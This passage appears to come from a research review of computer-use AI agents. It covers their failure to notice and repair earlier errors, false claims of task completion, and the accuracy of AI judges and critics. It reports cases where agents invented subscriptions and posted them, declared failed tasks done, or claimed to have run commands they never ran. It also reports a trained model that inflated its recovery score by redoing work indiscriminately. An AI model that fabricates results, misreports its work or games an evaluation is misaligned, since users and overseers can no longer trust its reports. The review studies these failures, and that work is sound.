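Errors that had spread to other apps were especially hard to repair. In one run, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had to list the user's recurring charges. It never opened the seven automatic payments in the banking app and invented four subscriptions instead. It saved these in a memo and published them in a post 50 steps after the original mistake. Correcting the post alone would have left the memo wrong.

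There were 1,539 starting points of this kind. Agents returned to the app where the error began in 33 percent of continuations when given no hint, 39 percent when given a warning, and 93 percent when given the error's location. No agent recovered without going back, but only 9 percent recovered even when given the location.

### When the screenshot is gone

Each agent kept only its 20 most recent screenshots, so at the last starting point, 25 steps after the root cause, it could no longer see the screen where it had made the mistake.

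| Steps since the root cause | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 619 | 483 | 401 | 320 | 247 | 180 |
| Recovered without a hint | 48 | 24 | 16 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Recovery rate | 7.8% | 5.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% | 2.0% | 0% |

Hu and colleagues describe the final drop as a collapse and consider the lost screenshot a key cause. The recovery counts are weak evidence for this because they fall only from five to zero. If the chance of recovery were the same at both points, all five recoveries would fall at step 20 about 6 times in 100. The later starting points also exclude errors that had already been noticed, so a larger share of the remaining errors are hard to notice.

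The agents' actions provide better evidence. Across more than 1,500 continuations, the weaker models returned to the original app less often as the delay grew, and the rate dropped sharply once the screenshot was no longer in their memory.

### Training on repairs

Hu and colleagues tested whether agents recover badly from errors because they learn mostly from successful runs. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on clean successes and another on 8,577 runs in which the agent repaired an earlier error. They used hints to obtain many of these repairs, then removed the hints from the training data so that the model had to learn to find the error itself.

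| Training | Flagged the error | Recovered | Success from a clean start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 19.8% | 0.4% | 9.2% |
| Clean successes | 22.2% | 0.4% | 13.8% |
| Repairs | 31.9% | 10.3% | 24.5% |
| Repairs from tasks without the usual checks | 23.8% | 13.0% | 17.2% |

Training on repairs improved both task performance and recovery, while training on about the same amount of text from clean successes improved only task performance. Even the repair-trained model never recovered once 20 or more steps had passed since the root cause.

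The last row shows a weakness of the test. The researchers trained the copy in that row without checking whether its training tasks fitted together and could expose wrong answers. It recovered most often, although it flagged fewer errors and completed fewer tasks from a clean start than the copy trained on checked repairs. Hu and colleagues explain that it had learned to redo earlier work indiscriminately. This raises its score on OS-RecoveryEval because every continuation there contains an error. In ordinary use, the agent would often redo work that was already correct.

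Agents seem to have some ability to repair errors without training. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) pushed agents off course partway through tasks they could normally complete, then checked whether they returned to the earlier state. Agents seldom did so when they simply carried on. When the researchers told them to restore that state and showed them a screenshot of it, the success rate rose more than tenfold. The agents could evidently undo many of the changes, but the screenshot showed them the right state, so the experiment tests whether they can repair an error more than whether they notice one.

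### What the awareness rate leaves out

The awareness rates in OS-RecoveryEval come from an AI judge, GPT 5.6-Terra, that searched each agent's reasoning for a statement that earlier work had gone wrong. The judge agreed with people on 92 percent of 245 continuations, with a kappa of 0.77, so the labels are fairly reliable. But the rates would miss an agent that noticed a problem without writing it down. The prompt also told agents to inspect the logs and the screenshot, which may have made them check more than usual.

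The continuations begin after the wrong action, so they don't show whether the agent hesitated before taking it. The agent that opened the wrong calendar might have compared the two options first, or it might have clicked without hesitating. Either way, it would enter the test with the five events still to create. Researchers could look for hesitation in the 619 original runs, but Hu and colleagues didn't label it.

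There is also no comparison with continuations that contained no error, so we can't tell how often an agent would report a problem that didn't exist. An agent that always wrote "something may have gone wrong earlier" could get a high awareness rate without noticing any error.

### False success

An agent that misses its mistake may go on to report that the task is done. This is called a false success.

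*CURA* (2026) reports how often two agents were right when they claimed to have completed a task, using 361 OSWorld tasks. An agent built on Qwen3.7-Plus solved 290 tasks and claimed completion 331 times, and 81 percent of those claims were true. The weaker UI-TARS-1.5-7B solved 113 and claimed completion 214 times, and only 45 percent of its claims were true.

Yet the stronger agent falsely claimed success on 64 of the 71 tasks it failed, or about nine in ten. UI-TARS-1.5-7B did so on just under half of its failures. It declared failure 142 times, while the stronger agent never did. A user who relied on the agent's own report would get fewer bad results from the stronger agent but almost no warning of them.

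Web agents also often declare failed tasks complete when researchers make the tasks harder. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered websites to create obstacles. Four of six agents that read pages as text declared the task complete in at least 99 percent of runs, and between 54 and 85 percent of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared the task complete in only about 65 percent of runs, but more than half of those runs had also failed.

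In one of these runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return request to an online shop and received a forged success message. It had no reason to doubt the button it had pressed, and it declared the task done without checking the order's status, which was the only way to discover the problem.

### Can an AI judge tell?

Researchers often use AI models to decide whether an agent succeeded, especially when no program can check the result. Sun and colleagues tested how well this works using OSReward, a benchmark of 1,019 agent runs on websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android. Three annotators independently labelled each run, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. They judged 440 runs successful and 579 unsuccessful.

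The researchers then gave 27 AI judges the task, the last five screenshots, and all of the agent's written reasoning and actions from each run. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, at 89.7 percent, just ahead of GPT-5.5.

The judges made the same kind of mistake as the agents. They accepted failed runs about three times as often as they rejected successful ones. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. Accepting an incomplete task accounted for two thirds of all the judges' errors. In one case, several judges accepted a run in which the agent said it had run "git status", although the command never appeared in the terminal.

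The judges did much worse on 284 difficult runs, averaging 52 percent accuracy. Human annotators had disagreed about many of these runs. Claude Opus 4.8 again did best, at 69.7 percent, but a judge that called every run a failure would have scored the same. Qwen3-VL-30B identified only 1.5 percent of the failures in this set.

Sun and colleagues changed the judges' input to find out what the judges relied on. Removing the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7 percent of verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 points. Showing fewer or different screenshots, or removing the marker from the click position, changed 5 to 7 percent of verdicts and hardly affected accuracy. Rerunning the same judge with some randomness changed 6 to 9 percent of verdicts.

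This suggests that the judges relied more on the text than on the screen, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the researchers removed all the text but always left at least one screenshot. The audit of 150 failed runs described earlier did remove all the screenshots, and its two judges changed 8 and 9 percent of their verdicts. Both rates are still well below 22.7 percent, although the judges and runs were different.

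Relying on the text is often sensible, because it records what the agent typed and did before the last few screenshots. Removing the reasoning but keeping the actions lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points. Relying on the text is risky when the agent's account is wrong. On the difficult runs, judges found failures caused by perception and action errors harder to catch than those caused by bad reasoning or planning, which they could often recognise from the text.

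Adding more judges helped little because they tended to make the same mistakes. A majority vote of the best three was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone.

### What this means for AI-labelled breakdowns

When an AI judge decides which runs failed, any breakdown of those failures leaves out the failed runs it accepted as successes. Suppose 40 of 100 failures come from misreading and 60 from bad plans. If the judge catches half of the misreadings and 80 percent of the bad plans, it will find 20 misreadings and 48 bad plans, so misreading will appear to cause 29 percent of failures instead of 40. These numbers are invented, but the pattern in OSReward implies that misreading would be underestimated.

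Many of the breakdowns in earlier sections avoid this problem because a program decided which runs had failed. The AI model only had to name the cause, a task Sun and colleagues didn't test. A similar bias is still likely. In the chart example from *CUADebug*, the agent wrote that "Points and Lines" was selected when it wasn't. A judge that accepted this claim would place the mistake elsewhere, perhaps in the plan or in a later failure to check. The risk is greatest when the judge works from written summaries, as in *ChainWorld*.

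However, AI judges don't always identify planning as the main cause of failure. In the study of unfamiliar phone apps, Gemini attributed most failures to planning, while Qwen attributed them to grounding and execution. Breakdowns by a single AI judge may therefore understate how often agents misread controls, but there is no reliable way to correct for this.

OS-RecoveryEval partly shares this problem. People labelled its causes, but GPT 5.6-Terra classified whether agents had recovered, with instructions to rely mainly on the text record and secondarily on the screenshots. In a check of 245 continuations, the model and the human labellers each counted 29 recoveries, but they agreed on only 22. The overall recovery rates are probably about right, although individual recoveries are less certain.

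Critics, which are models that review an action before the agent carries it out, can learn to look more closely at the screen. Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* that existing critics tend to rely on the agent's stated intention, and may approve an action with a sensible intention even when its coordinates point somewhere else.

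Their own critic is given a mark at the position of the proposed click and first identifies what lies under it. During training, they hid the agent's stated intention from the critic in 30 percent of the examples. With this critic, Gemini 3 Flash's average success on three benchmarks rose from 41.4 to 50.4 percent, while the three existing critics that gave written feedback lowered it at least slightly. Part of the gain came from a running summary of the agent's progress, which the critic also supplied. A judge that labels failures could use the same kind of mark and describe the control under each click before reading the agent's own description of it.
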